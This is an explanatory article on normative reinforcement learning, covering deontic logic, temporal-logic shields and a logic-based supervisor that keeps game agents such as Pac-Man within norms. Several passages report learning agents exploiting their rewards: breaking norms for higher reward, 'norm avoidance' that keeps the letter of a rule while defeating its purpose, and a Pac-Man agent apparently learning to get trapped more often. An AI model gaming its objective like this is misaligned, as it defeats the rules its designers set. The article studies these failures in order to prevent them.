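# Normative reinforcement learning: teaching agents to follow social, ethical and legal norms

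## What does it mean to guide a learning agent by norms?

Normative reinforcement learning studies agents that learn a task by trial and error but must follow social, ethical or legal rules about how they carry it out. The field takes its learner from reinforcement learning, a program that tries out actions, collects numerical rewards and comes to favour whatever earns most. The rules and the methods for reasoning about them come from machine ethics and deontic logic (the logic of obligation and permission). Most of the formal work uses small simulated worlds, but researchers have recently asked the same questions about language models.

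### A delivery robot and its reward

A delivery robot in a simulated town starts at a shop, and the customer is waiting on the far side of a park that the town has closed to vehicles. Crossing the park takes four moves, and going around by road takes eight. The robot's first move commits it to one route or the other. The designer gives it 100 points when the parcel arrives and nothing before that.

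The usual model of such a world is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states (here, where the robot is), a set of actions (which way it moves), a probability of reaching each next state from each state and action, and a reward function $R$ that attaches a number to each step. A policy, written $\pi$, is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return, and the return from time $t$ onward is

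$$G_t = \sum_{i=0}^{\infty} \gamma^i R(s_{t+i}, a_{t+i}, s_{t+i+1})$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes a late reward worth less than an early one. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent that crosses the park gets the 100 points on its fourth move, which makes them worth 0.9³ × 100 = 72.9 at the start. An agent that takes the road gets them on its eighth move, so they are worth 0.9⁷ × 100, or about 47.8.

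Those two figures are values of the action-value function $Q^\pi(s,a)$, the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following policy $\pi$ after that. A common algorithm, Q-learning, starts with rough guesses and corrects them after every move:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right)$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the new state, and the learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. In a small world the agent keeps its Q-values in a table. In a large one a neural network estimates them, which is called deep reinforcement learning. Either way, the robot learns a Q-value of 72.9 for the park and 47.8 for the road, so it crosses the park every time.

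The agent has learned correctly, but the park's closure doesn't affect any reward, so no amount of training could make it matter. Reinforcement learners put high reward above all else, as Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) observe in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, and they often learn to break human norms as a result. In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) put this in philosophical terms by treating the reward function as the agent's self-interest. A move is then right from the standpoint of self-interest if it belongs to the policy that collects the most reward. Morality and law are separate domains with a similar structure. The same move can be right in one domain and wrong in another, and a learner that has only the task reward has access only to the domain of self-interest.

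### Obligations, prohibitions, permissions and what counts as what

A norm is a rule about how one ought to behave, and it can be broken. Neufeld and colleagues give an ethical example (help an injured person), a social one (stay in the right lane when not passing) and a legal one (stop at a red light). Deontic logic instead sorts norms by what they do. An obligation requires something, such as stopping at a red light. A prohibition is an obligation not to do something, such as making phone calls in a library. A permission allows something. A weak permission is just the absence of a prohibition, while a strong permission explicitly makes an exception to another rule, like a sign that lets residents drive down a closed street. Most norms also have a condition. Logicians write O(p | q) for "p is obligatory when q", and use F and P in the same way for prohibition and permission.

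All of these regulate conduct, while a constitutive norm defines what counts as what. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) gives the example that taking an item from a shop and leaving without paying counts as stealing, unless the person manages the store. Without such a rule, a ban on stealing could not be applied to anything a camera records.

Even one traffic rule can require at least four norms of different kinds. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, considers a traffic code that forbids proceeding at a red light but permits a right turn there if it is safe. Human drivers fill in the rest without noticing, but a program needs a constitutive norm stating that turning right counts as proceeding, since otherwise the permission would not be an exception to the prohibition. It also needs at least one more constitutive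 norm to define safety, for instance that moving within a metre of another object counts as unsafe. Neufeld defines a normative system, a set of norms that apply together, as the constitutive norms, the regulative norms and a priority relation for settling conflicts among them.

A river around the park would also keep the robot out, but it would change the model's transition probabilities, so that driving into the water never leads to the other bank. The town's closure order leaves those probabilities unchanged, so the robot can still enter the park, though someone may then have grounds to complain.

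*Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes norms from constraints on the grounds that norms can be violated and should tolerate exceptions. In its example, one driverless taxi speeds through a 50 km/h zone on a dry, empty road to save time, and another does the same because its passenger is having a medical emergency. The first taxi earns a fine, while the second can expect the authority to waive it. A constraint, such as a speed limiter in the engine, would have stopped both from speeding. Norms also still apply after a violation. The agent may have to accept a sanction or repair damage, and some duties, known as contrary-to-duty obligations, arise only because the agent has broken another one.

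Allen, Wallach and Smit raised this choice as early as 2006, in *Why Machine Ethics?*. They expected engineers to treat ethics as one more set of constraints on a working program, and asked whether those constraints should be hard, never to be violated, or soft, open to stretching in pursuit of other goals. They thought this approach would produce a "bounded morality" that is inoffensive as long as every situation fits what the designers foresaw. Slavkovik and colleagues argue that constraints can exactly cover every good and bad situation only in small controlled environments.

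### Why not put a price on each bad act?

The obvious fix is to subtract a penalty when the robot enters the park. This lowers the robot's value for that route, currently 72.9, by the same amount, so a penalty above about 25 makes it take the road instead.

That works for one rule in one town. But if the designer doubles the reward for a delivery to 200, the gap between the routes also doubles, to about 50, and a penalty of 30 no longer keeps the robot out. The right penalty depends on the value of the parcel, the lengths of the routes and the discount factor, none of which is related to why the town closed the park. Neufeld separates the question of when to punish from that of how much, and notes that earlier work on ethical learners had discussed neither at length.

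Deciding when to punish is the harder task to do by hand. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2021) gives the example of a robotic vacuum cleaner, for which there are "myriad unacceptable ways" to clean a room, such as breaking a vase or harming a cat. A designer who sets penalties for both of these will still have left out others, such as breaking a lamp. If a normative system includes constitutive norms, recognising a violation can take several steps of reasoning, so the designer may be unable to list the violations even in principle.

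One response is to learn the missing rules from human behaviour. Wu and Lin, in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017), combine a policy drawn from human behaviour with the one the agent learns, so that the designer can concentrate on the task. They assume that most human behaviour is ethical, whatever goal the person is pursuing. This saves a lot of work, but it treats any bad habit that is common enough as acceptable.

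Knoks and Slavkovik object to the arithmetic itself, pointing out that reasons for and against an action usually come in different kinds and that it is odd to suppose they always add up like numbers. Smoking a cigarette, for example, is good in one respect because it is pleasant and bad in another because it is unhealthy, but a single reward signal can represent only one respect. Alcaraz argues that trading an ethical score against task performance may be fine where ethics is a matter of compromise, but that it suits norms badly, because complying with a norm is an obligation rather than one preference among several.

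### Four places where guidance can enter

Norms can guide a learning agent through its reward signal, the choice among actions, the choice among whole policies, or its training data and instructions. Some systems use more than one of these.

Guidance through the reward still uses a penalty, but the designer no longer decides when to apply it. In the system Neufeld describes, a separate reasoning module, the normative supervisor, translates the current state and the norms into a logical theory. A theorem prover then checks whether the theory forbids the action the agent took, and the agent receives a punishment if it does. For the delivery robot, someone would write down once that vehicles may not enter the park and that the footpath, the lawn and the bandstand all count as the park. The prover would then check each of the robot's actions against those statements.

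The same supervisor can also act on the agent's choice of actions. In its original form, it filters out forbidden actions and the agent picks the best of the rest. If every available action breaks some norm, the supervisor scores each by how much of the normative system it violates and recommends the one that violates least. A robot that had already learned to prefer the park would keep its reward function and Q-values, but it would take the road because the supervisor had removed "enter the park" from its options.

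Some effects of a policy show up only over a whole run. If ice sometimes slides the robot across the park boundary, no single action is to blame, so it makes more sense to measure how often a policy ends up in the park and how many parcels it delivers. Neufeld and colleagues, working with the arcade game Pac-Man, try many penalty sizes and choose among the resulting policies with a measure that the user can define. They worry that when some risk of breaking the top norm is unavoidable, an agent that ranks norms strictly will neglect its task and every lesser norm to reduce that risk slightly.

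Training data and instructions can convey norms to an agent before it starts acting or while it acts. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) uses the language model Delphi as its example of learning from moral judgements. Delphi used 1.7 million annotations from the Commonsense Norm Bank. Stories and demonstrations can also serve as training data. A robot that watches couriers take the long way round can infer a reward function that makes that route best, a technique known as inverse reinforcement learning. A language model can be given the rule in its prompt.

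Guidance by norms "rather than by reward alone" can still reach the agent as reward. Neufeld's supervisor uses logic to reach its conclusions, but the learner receives them as negative rewards. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed behavior. Both still count as normative guidance because the information comes from a norm that somebody wrote down, judged or acted out independently of the task, and that a designer can amend without changing the points for delivery. However, the agent can exploit a reward based on a norm like any other reward. It may follow the letter of the norm while defeating its purpose, which Alcaraz calls norm avoidance.

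### Where the idea came from

The field's basic vocabulary comes from *Artificial Morality* (Allen, Smit and Wallach, 2005), which divides approaches to building a moral machine into top-down, bottom-up and hybrid. A top-down designer starts from principles and turns them into code. *Adaptive reinforcement learning of multi-agent ethically-aligned behaviours* (2023) lists Kant's categorical imperative as a typical starting point, along with the doctrine of double effect, which allows some harms as side effects but not as means. Such programs are well suited to formal verification but adapt poorly to change. A bottom-up designer has the machine learn proper conduct from examples or experience. This approach copes better with messy environments but leaves people unsure exactly what the machine has learned. Hybrid approaches try to combine the transparency of top-down design with the flexibility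 of bottom-up learning.

The survey *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer et al., 2020) classifies reinforcement learning as a bottom-up approach. That is correct for pure reward learning, but much of normative reinforcement learning is hybrid because it adds explicit norms to an agent that learns by trial and error.

Later authors usually cite *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making* (Abel, MacGlashan and Littman, 2016) as the starting point. The paper was a reaction against rule-based systems, which cannot reason about conditions that nobody encoded or act sensibly while unsure what is ethical. Its alternative was a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent cannot see the full state and holds beliefs about it. The hidden part includes the true ethical utility function, so the agent has to learn what is right as it learns anything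 else, by acting and observing.

Abel and colleagues illustrate this with Cake or Death, a problem from Stuart Armstrong. An agent gives equal probability to two hypotheses: baking people cakes is ethical and worth 1 point, or killing three people is ethical and worth 3. Baking straight away has an expected value of 0.5 and killing straight away 1.5. Asking a companion first carries no penalty, and doing whatever the answer favours has an expected value of 2, so the best policy is to ask. In Armstrong's formulation, the agent's objective changed with its beliefs, and the agent could sometimes do better by avoiding information. Abel and colleagues keep the objective fixed and let only the beliefs change, so the agent has no incentive to avoid information.

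In their other example, a robot must fetch an object from a room that may be on fire, without knowing whether its owner cares more about the object or the robot. Asking the owner lowers the robot's score by half a point. Abel and colleagues conclude that the robot should ask if there is a fire, but their printed values support this only for some beliefs about the owner's preference. If the robot thinks both preferences are equally likely, taking the slow, safe route without asking scores 5.7, while asking first scores at most 5.6. Asking is better only when the robot thinks it more than about 62% likely, but not nearly certain, that the owner prizes the object.

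Knoks and Slavkovik credit the framework with a definite moral standard, which many later systems lack. They also point out that in the state where killing earns 3 points, killing three people is the morally best action, because the model has no other standard by which to judge it wrong. Abel and colleagues combine the task (fetching the object) and the ethics (respecting the owner's wishes) in a single reward function. Most of the later work has tried to separate the two.

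### How large the field is

Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, searched seven databases for work that combines the two subjects and got 605 results, from which they kept papers published before 4 January 2024. It is unclear how many they kept, because they report 62 in the introduction and 48 in the method section. Contributions rose steadily from 2020 and peaked in 2023, the last full year the search covered. The counts below come from the review's listings, and some papers fall into more than one category.

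| Sorted by | Number of papers |
|---|---|
| Part of the learner that the researchers changed | reward function 22; policy 8; value function 3; objective function 2; other 4 |
| Type of reinforcement learning | ordinary 14; multi-objective (several separate rewards) 13; inverse 7; constrained or safe 3; partially observable 2; other 5 |
| Source of the ethics | human expert values 13; duties and rules 12; consequences 11; virtue 4; unspecified 5 |
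| Test setting | movement with conflicting goals or values 10; fair sharing of resources 7; forbidden or preferred states 6; sophisticated simulations 2; other 10 |

The reward function is clearly the most common place to introduce norms. The figures for ethical theory are less reliable, because most authors did not state a theory and the reviewers assigned one. By default, the reviewers classified a paper as consequentialist if it did not mention coding rules or norms. Few of the papers specify whose ethics the agent is supposed to follow.

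The literature up to 2023 also offers little basis for ranking one approach above another, because research teams rarely shared a test setting and generally measured their agents against baselines that had no ethical component. Vishwanath and colleagues consider it settled that multi-objective and constrained learning can produce a good deal of ethical behaviour, and they want researchers to turn to how the ethics is represented. They are particularly doubtful about grid worlds with forbidden areas, such as the delivery robot's. In many of these, they found it hard to see what made the example ethical rather than an ordinary exercise in safe or constrained learning.

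## Why is a norm hard to express as a safety constraint?

A designer could treat keeping a delivery robot out of a park as a safe reinforcement learning problem and use the existing tools for it. The designer writes a logical formula for what must never happen, and a program works out which actions would risk it, so nobody has to choose the size of a penalty. Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni, in *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), studied how far these tools could enforce norms. Their method handles many norms, including those with exceptions, but fails on duties that arise only after the agent has violated another duty.

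### Temporal logic and shields

Safe reinforcement learning often uses linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for statements about sequences of events, to state requirements. The designer labels each state of the Markov decision process with the simple statements that are true in it, such as "in the park" or "carrying a parcel". As the agent moves, it traces an infinite sequence of states, called a path, and an LTL formula is either true or false of the whole path. LTL adds four operators to the usual "and", "or", "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→).

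| Formula | Reading | True of a path when |
|---|---|---|
| X p | next p | p is true at the next step |
| p U q | p until q | q is true now or later, and p is true at every step before that |
| F p | eventually p | p is true now or at some later step |
| G p | always p | p is true now and at every later step |

The park ban becomes G ¬park. Combining operators gives G(bay → X engine_off), which requires the robot's engine to be off one step after any moment it spends in a loading bay.

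Shields work with safety formulas. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) defines these as formulas for which every violation happens within a finite number of steps and cannot be repaired afterwards. G ¬park is a safety formula because the first step into the park breaks it permanently, but F delivered is not, because a late parcel may still arrive. Neufeld and colleagues define safety formulas more loosely, as those without U, which would include F, but all the formulas they build meet the stricter definition.

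A shield is a program that stops an agent from taking actions that could break the formula. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, explain shields with the example of a 100-litre hot-water tank. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, and up to 1 litre a second flows out. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must hold each new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. The agent's task is to save energy.

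To build the shield, a program combines the formula with a rough model of the tank. It treats the result as a game against an environment that may always make the worst possible move, and finds every situation from which the controller can stay safe forever. The shield then blocks any action that might lead out of that set, so it acts well before anything has gone wrong. In the example, it stops the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because from 94 litres, three seconds of inflow at the maximum rate with no outflow would fill the tank.

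A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses, or replace an unsafe choice with a safe one afterwards. In the second case, the agent may never learn to avoid unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training.

Later shields use probabilities to block actions that carry a high risk of breaking the formula. Most assume the designer knows the relevant transition probabilities. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues instead estimate a range for each probability from samples and shield the agent against the worst values in the range. This guarantees, with high confidence, that the risk of a violation stays below a chosen limit.

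### Why "obligatory" cannot mean "always"

The obvious way to put a norm into LTL is to translate "p is obligatory" as G p, "always p". Under this translation, "p is weakly permitted", meaning that p is not prohibited, becomes "not always not p". In LTL that is equivalent to F p, "eventually p", so F seems to be the matching operator for permission.

Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, tested this reading on an invented privacy act with the same structure as real Australian provisions. The act forbids collecting personal information without a court order, but excuses the offence if the collector destroys the information before looking at it. It also forbids collecting medical information, unless the collector has permission to collect personal information. Suppose an organisation without a court order collects both kinds, then destroys the personal information unread. This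 excuses the first offence, but collecting the medical information was still illegal, because the organisation never had permission to collect personal information. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, including high court judges and law professors, and all agreed.

Governatori's LTL formulas nevertheless classify the organisation as compliant. They translate the clause linking the two bans as "if nobody ever collects personal information, nobody ever collects medical information". The organisation did collect personal information, so the "if" part is false and the clause restricts nothing. Governatori concluded that LTL might be unsuitable for representing norms, but conceded that the example shows only that one particular translation fails.

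Neufeld and colleagues prove that every translation of this kind must fail. A state violates the obligation O(p | q) if q is true there and p is false. A path complies if it contains no such state. Suppose that some LTL formula, say Ob(p, q), represented the obligation itself and was true of exactly the paths that comply with it. The proof derives a contradiction from this:

1. Take an obligation that at least one path complies with. (An environment in which no path complied with any obligation would leave nothing to enforce.)
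2. Ob(p, q) is true of that path.
3. Because Ob(p, q) means "p is obligatory when q", its negation ¬Ob(p, q) must mean "p is not obligatory when q".
4. That is a permission to leave p undone, and nobody can violate a permission. The path therefore complies with it, so ¬Ob(p, q) is true of the path as well.
5. The path satisfies both a formula and its negation, which is impossible.

A norm is hard to express as a safety constraint because compliance works differently from truth. Someone who spends an afternoon in a library without touching a phone complies with a ban on phone calls, but would comply equally well with a rule that allowed calls, even though the library can't have both rules at once. An LTL formula and its negation can never both be true of the same path.

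The proof requires the negated formula to mean that the obligation does not hold. Dropping this requirement avoids the contradiction, but the formula then describes only behaviour that complies with the norm, not the norm itself.

### Describing the paths that comply

Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, had already taken this way out in a reply to Governatori. They thought it no surprise that "eventually" made a poor permission, since being allowed to collect data is quite different from being about to collect it. Instead of translating the act clause by clause, they described the behaviour that breaks it. Let A stand for collecting personal information, B for destroying it, C for having a court order and D for collecting medical information. A path violates the act if it satisfies

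$$F(\neg C \land (D \lor (A \land \neg F B)))$$

This formula picks out the paths on which, at some point, the organisation has no court order and either collects medical information or collects personal information that it never later destroys. A second formula picks out the paths that comply fully, and a third picks out those whose only violations are excused. Every path satisfies exactly one of the three, and the path of Governatori's organisation satisfies the first, the formula for violations.

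Neufeld and colleagues call Governatori's approach explicit representation and this one implicit representation. The distinction settles most of the dispute, because LTL has no operator for obligation, as Governatori argued, but can still describe who has complied, as Alechina and colleagues argued.

Governatori had anticipated such descriptions and thought they were of no use. He objected that people would first have to work out for themselves which paths break the law, and that checking those same paths against the resulting formula would tell them nothing new. The second objection matters little for a learning agent, because the formula will constrain paths that nobody has examined yet. The first is more serious, and answering it requires a program that can do the legal reasoning.

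A single obligation O(p | q) requires little reasoning. It is written as G(q → p), "always, if q then p". For example, G(red → stopped) is true of exactly the paths on which the car never moves at a red light. Its negation is true of the paths on which the car does so at least once, so it describes a violation rather than a permission.

Exceptions are harder to express. Norms are defeasible, meaning that they hold by default but an exception or a stronger rule can override them. LTL has no defaults. Adding a formula can only rule out more paths, so a new permission can't lift an earlier ban, and the designer has to rewrite the ban. If the town decides that robots carrying medicine may cross the park, G ¬park has to become G(¬medicine → ¬park). Where two duties conflict, the designer adds a condition to the weaker one so that it applies only when the stronger one doesn't. Doing this by hand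 for a whole traffic code would be slow and error-prone.

Neufeld and colleagues automate the translation of norms into a safety constraint. Their algorithm starts from norms written in defeasible deontic logic, which can express defaults, priorities and constitutive norms and already has a theorem prover. For every possible combination of labels, the prover derives what would be obligatory in a state with those labels and whether the state fulfils it. If it doesn't, the algorithm adds the combination to a list of bad states. The finished formula requires the agent to avoid every state on the list.

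*Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, 2023), a dissertation that extends this work, gives an example with two norms. One makes it obligatory to save electricity when a room is empty, and the other, a constitutive norm, states that having the lights off counts as saving it. The algorithm checks the four combinations of the labels "on" and "empty". The obligation doesn't apply while the room is occupied, and an empty room with the lights off fulfils it. Only an empty room with the lights on violates the obligation, so the algorithm produces G ¬(on ∧ empty).

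The general formula printed in both works needs a small correction because it identifies a bad combination only by the labels that are true in it. Under the medicine rule, the bad combination is "park" without "medicine", so the printed formula would ban every robot from the park. Listing the false labels as well fixes this.

The computation the algorithm needs grows exponentially with the number of labels, because each additional label doubles the number of combinations. The small game in Neufeld and colleagues' demonstrations has 29 labels, which makes about 537 million combinations. Neufeld suggests leaving out labels that don't appear in any norm. The algorithm has to run only once, before training, unless the norms change.

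Many norms cause a different problem because they are about what an agent does, while labels describe states. A second algorithm therefore replaces each action with the change it causes, so that stopping a car becomes "driving now, not driving next". This is accurate only if the action always causes that change and nothing else does. Neufeld gives the example of a driver who must sound the horn when an oncoming car swerves into the lane. If sounding the horn becomes "swerving now, not swerving next", a driver who sounds it without effect counts as having broken the rule, and one who does nothing counts as having obeyed if the other car stops swerving on its own.

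### Duties that begin with a violation

A more fundamental difficulty comes from contrary-to-duty obligations, which take effect when an agent breaks another obligation. The classic example is J. W. Forrester's 1984 "gentle murder" puzzle, in which you ought not to kill, but if you do kill, you ought to kill gently.

The second duty is not an exception to the first. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter, 2023) explains the difference between exceptions and duties of this kind with another standard puzzle. A cottage must not have a fence, but if it has one, the fence must be white. A cottage by the sea may have a fence. The rule about the sea is an exception, so a fence there breaks no rule and can be any colour. The rule about white fences is a contrary-to-duty obligation. Painting an inland fence white is better than leaving it another colour, but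 the fence still shouldn't be there. Rewriting the rule as "a fence is allowed if it is white" would permit white fences inland, which the original ban forbids.

A formula that describes compliant paths must either accept or reject a path that contains a gentle murder. Neufeld and colleagues define a standard for each choice. A path is fully compliant if it violates no obligation, and weakly compliant if it fulfils the duty that each violation triggers.

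| Path | Under full compliance | Under weak compliance |
|---|---|---|
| No killing | accepted | accepted |
| Gentle killing | rejected | accepted |
| Brutal killing | rejected | rejected |

Under full compliance, no accepted path contains a killing, so the duty to kill gently never comes into force. Removing it wouldn't change which paths the formula accepts. Under weak compliance, the ban on killing is redundant, because the duty to kill gently is enough to accept the first two paths and reject the third. Neufeld and colleagues prove both results for cases where the first duty (here, the ban on killing) doesn't interact with other norms and no further duty applies when the second is violated.

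Weak compliance is a reasonable standard where the second duty makes amends for breaking the first, as destroying the data does in the privacy act. Neufeld calls such duties compensatory and contrasts them with duties for sub-ideal situations, such as the duty to kill gently in the murder puzzle. Killing gently does not make up for the murder, and a formula that accepts gentle killings would allow an agent to commit any number of them.

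Using both formulas in order of preference would restore the missing ranking, with no killing first, gentle killing second and brutal killing last. Neufeld and colleagues suggest something similar as future work, in which an agent with several objectives pursues full compliance where possible and settles for weak compliance where full compliance is unlikely. But an agent that only applied the two formulas to whole paths would still treat one gentle murder and ten as equally bad. An agent that can't avoid a first violation also needs a reason to avoid the next one, which requires measuring how much a path violates the norms.

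### The merchant in the forest

Neufeld and colleagues built a game to demonstrate their formulas. A merchant has to cross a forest, laid out as a grid, to reach a market. It earns rewards for extracting wood from trees or ore from rocks, for picking up what it has extracted, and for delivering goods to the market. Bandits attack in the dangerous areas, where the merchant can fight, hand over its goods or try to escape, though escape always fails in the version used here. Without norms, the best strategy is to collect everything along the way and fight the bandits.

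They picked the best path by hand from among those that obeyed each formula, rather than running the formulas as shields, because the shielding tool was still under development. The results therefore show what behaviour the formulas allow, but not how well an agent would learn under them.

The environmentally friendly merchant must do nothing that counts as deforestation. Picking up wood counts as deforestation, but the merchant may pick some up if it isn't carrying any already. From these norms the algorithm produces

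$$G\big((at\_wood \land has\_wood) \rightarrow \neg(at\_wood \land X\, at\_collected)\big)$$

The label "at_collected" marks a cell where the merchant has just picked something up, so the formula bans picking up wood while already carrying some. The best path that obeys it reaches the market with exactly one piece of wood. The algorithm has combined a chain of constitutive norms with an exception. The formula doesn't mention deforestation, though, so someone who read it would learn what the merchant may not do, but not why.

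On this path the merchant still cuts down trees whose wood it has to leave behind, because cutting earns a small reward. Neufeld and colleagues therefore add a norm that cutting a tree also counts as deforestation, and extend the exception to match. The new formula stops the merchant from cutting any tree while it is carrying wood, and on the best path it now cuts only one.

The new formula can also forbid too much. It represents cutting as "at a tree now, at wood next", which also describes walking from a cell with a tree to a neighbouring cell where wood is already on the ground. A merchant carrying wood would be unable to take that step, although it would harm no tree. The demonstration's map has no such pair of cells, so the problem doesn't affect its result.

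The pacifist merchant has a contrary-to-duty obligation. It must stay out of dangerous areas, but if it is in one, it must negotiate, and handing over its goods counts as negotiating. The map has two dangerous areas. The merchant can't leave the area around its home without passing through one, but it can go around the other.

Full compliance reduces to G ¬at_danger, meaning the merchant must never be in a dangerous area, so it can never leave home. For weak compliance, Neufeld and colleagues remove the ban on dangerous areas and run the algorithm again. The resulting formula requires only that a merchant in danger have goods now and none at the next step. It doesn't discourage the merchant from entering dangerous areas, so the best path goes through both, even though one is avoidable. The sensible course is to accept the unavoidable violation, give the bandits the goods and stay out of the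 second area. The merchant does this when they replace the formula with the normative supervisor, which checks its actions against the norms as it travels.

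## Can a separate reasoner keep an agent within its norms?

The normative supervisor checks one action at a time, so it can keep an agent within its norms only when a permitted action is available. It does not stop the agent from reaching states where every action is forbidden. Researchers have tried several ways to add the foresight needed to avoid such states.

### From norms to permitted actions

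The supervisor sits between the agent's sensors and its policy. It writes the norms in defeasible deontic logic. Besides defeasible rules, this logic has strict rules, which allow no exceptions, and defeaters. A defeater proves nothing by itself and can only block a defeasible rule, which makes it a natural way to write a permission. The town's park ban and its exception for medicine would be

$$vehicle \Rightarrow_O \neg park \qquad\qquad medicine \rightsquigarrow_O park$$

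where the first arrow marks a defeasible rule, the second a defeater, and the subscript O an obligation. To derive an obligation, a theorem prover called SPINdle looks for a rule that supports it and whose conditions hold. It then checks every rule that points the other way, and accepts the obligation only if each of those rules either doesn't apply or loses to a stronger one. In temporal logic the town had to rewrite its ban to let medicine through. Here it adds a line.

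*Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2022) tested the supervisor on the arcade game Pac-Man. The player moves through a maze eating food pellets for 10 points each, loses a point per move and gets 500 points for clearing the maze. Two ghosts kill Pac-Man on contact, but after he eats a "power pellet" they are "scared" for a while, and eating one earns 200 points. The "vegan" norm forbids eating ghosts.

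Suppose Pac-Man is at column 2, row 3, and a scared ghost is two cells north, at column 2, row 5. The supervisor and the policy then make one decision as follows.

1. The supervisor turns the positions, the ghost's scared state and the available actions (four directions and stopping) into logical facts.
2. It generates the constitutive norms that matter in this state. The ghost is one step from the cell north of Pac-Man, so it counts as being in range to the north.
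3. It adds the ban on eating ghosts, and a rule that extends this ban to going north whenever a scared ghost is in range there.
4. SPINdle finds that both rules apply and that nothing overrides them, so it derives a prohibition on going north. No rule forbids the other four actions, which are therefore weakly permitted.
5. The policy takes whichever of those four has the highest Q-value.

The ghost moves at random and might not have moved toward Pac-Man. Neufeld and colleagues chose to treat any move that could end in Pac-Man eating a ghost as a violation.

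The prover considers only the agent's current state, so it avoids the exponential growth in computation that comes with temporal-logic formulas. Its running time grows in proportion to the size of the theory. On a laptop it averaged 1.1 milliseconds per decision, though the theories rarely exceeded 50 rules. The prover has to run before every action, and Neufeld and colleagues expect this delay to limit the supervisor where large amounts of data need very fast processing.

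### When every action breaks a norm

When Pac-Man is in a corridor with a scared ghost on each side, moving either way could lead to eating one. So could staying put, since a ghost may walk into Pac-Man's cell. The supervisor then looks for the lesser evil. For each action, it assumes that the action is obligatory and runs the prover again. The action's score is the number of rules that the prover applied minus the number that the assumption defeated. The policy chooses among the actions with the highest score.

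Neufeld and colleagues took the idea from Kumārila, a seventh-century Indian philosopher who discussed conflicting commands in the Vedas and preferred the command that clashes with the fewest others. The method is fast, taking about 46 milliseconds on average in the tests. But it counts rules without weighting them by importance, so two trivial breaches can count as worse than one grave one, and splitting one norm into two rules changes the score.

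The score can handle the contrary-to-duty obligations that the temporal-logic formulas could not. Neufeld and colleagues added a norm that if Pac-Man does eat a ghost, it must be standing still. They then replayed a recorded state with one ghost directly to the east and another around a corner to the northwest. Going west, going east and stopping all break the vegan norm, but going west or east also breaks the new norm. The supervisor recommended stopping and still logged a violation.

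### Vegan Pac-Man over a thousand games

For the main test, Neufeld and colleagues trained two policies for 250 games each, without giving either any information about the norm. The "hungry" policy learned to hunt scared ghosts. The "safe" policy avoided all ghosts because its training did not distinguish scared ones from dangerous ones. Each policy then played 1,000 games with the supervisor and 1,000 without, in a maze with 97 food pellets.

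| Policy | Supervisor | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | no | 90.9% | 1,608 | 1.74 |
| Hungry | yes | 90.7% | 1,210 | 0.04 |
| Safe | no | 90.5% | 1,208 | 0.07 |
| Safe | yes | 91.4% | 1,217 | 0.02 |

The hungry agent almost stopped eating ghosts and won as often as before. Its score fell by about 398 points a game, roughly 340 of which it would have earned by eating the ghosts it now left alone.

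The supervisor logs the circumstances whenever it finds no permitted action, and the researchers used these logs to trace nearly all the remaining violations to the corridor trap. The logs also helped explain why the agent ate one blue ghost in 100 games of a "vegetarian" variant that protected only blue ghosts. If Pac-Man and a ghost reach a power pellet at the same moment, the ghost becomes scared just in time for Pac-Man to eat it. No norm had forbidden the move, so the researchers added one. Readable reasons were useful here because a table of Q-values would have given no hint of the cause. *Normative Narrator* (Neufeld and van Berkel, 2026) describes a successor that uses a different reasoning engine and aims to explain the agent's behaviour as well as guide it.

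Another variant showed a drawback of keeping the norms out of the policy. Neufeld and colleagues forbade Pac-Man to touch the power pellets, which it doesn't need in order to win, so that no ghost would become scared. It ate no ghosts, but it won only 13.9% of its games. The policy had not learned this ban, so it kept steering Pac-Man toward the pellets. When the supervisor removed that move, the next best action was sometimes to stop, and Pac-Man could stand there until a ghost killed it. The ban also created four places where ghosts could trap Pac-Man, and the supervisor would not let it escape by eating a pellet.

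A filter doesn't remove the 200 points for each ghost, so a learner is still rewarded for every violation it can't avoid. In one variant, Pac-Man was allowed to eat ghosts freely once it had broken the vegan norm. It committed 55 violations in 1,000 games and ate 97 ghosts, while the hungry agent had eaten 43 under the plain norm. Neufeld and colleagues think it learned from the extra rewards to get trapped more often. The rise in first offences from 43 to 55 is small enough to be chance, but it gave them a reason to build the norms into the learning itself.

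### The same prover as a judge

Neufeld did this by giving the agent a second reward function, which the prover computes during training:

$$R_N(s,a) = \begin{cases} p & \text{if the norms forbid } a \text{ in state } s \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $p$ is a negative number. The agent keeps one set of Q-values for its task and another for its violations, which is a simple case of multi-objective reinforcement learning. Neufeld calls a policy ethical if no other policy has a better expected total of violation rewards from any state. The goal is to find the ethical policy that does best at the task.

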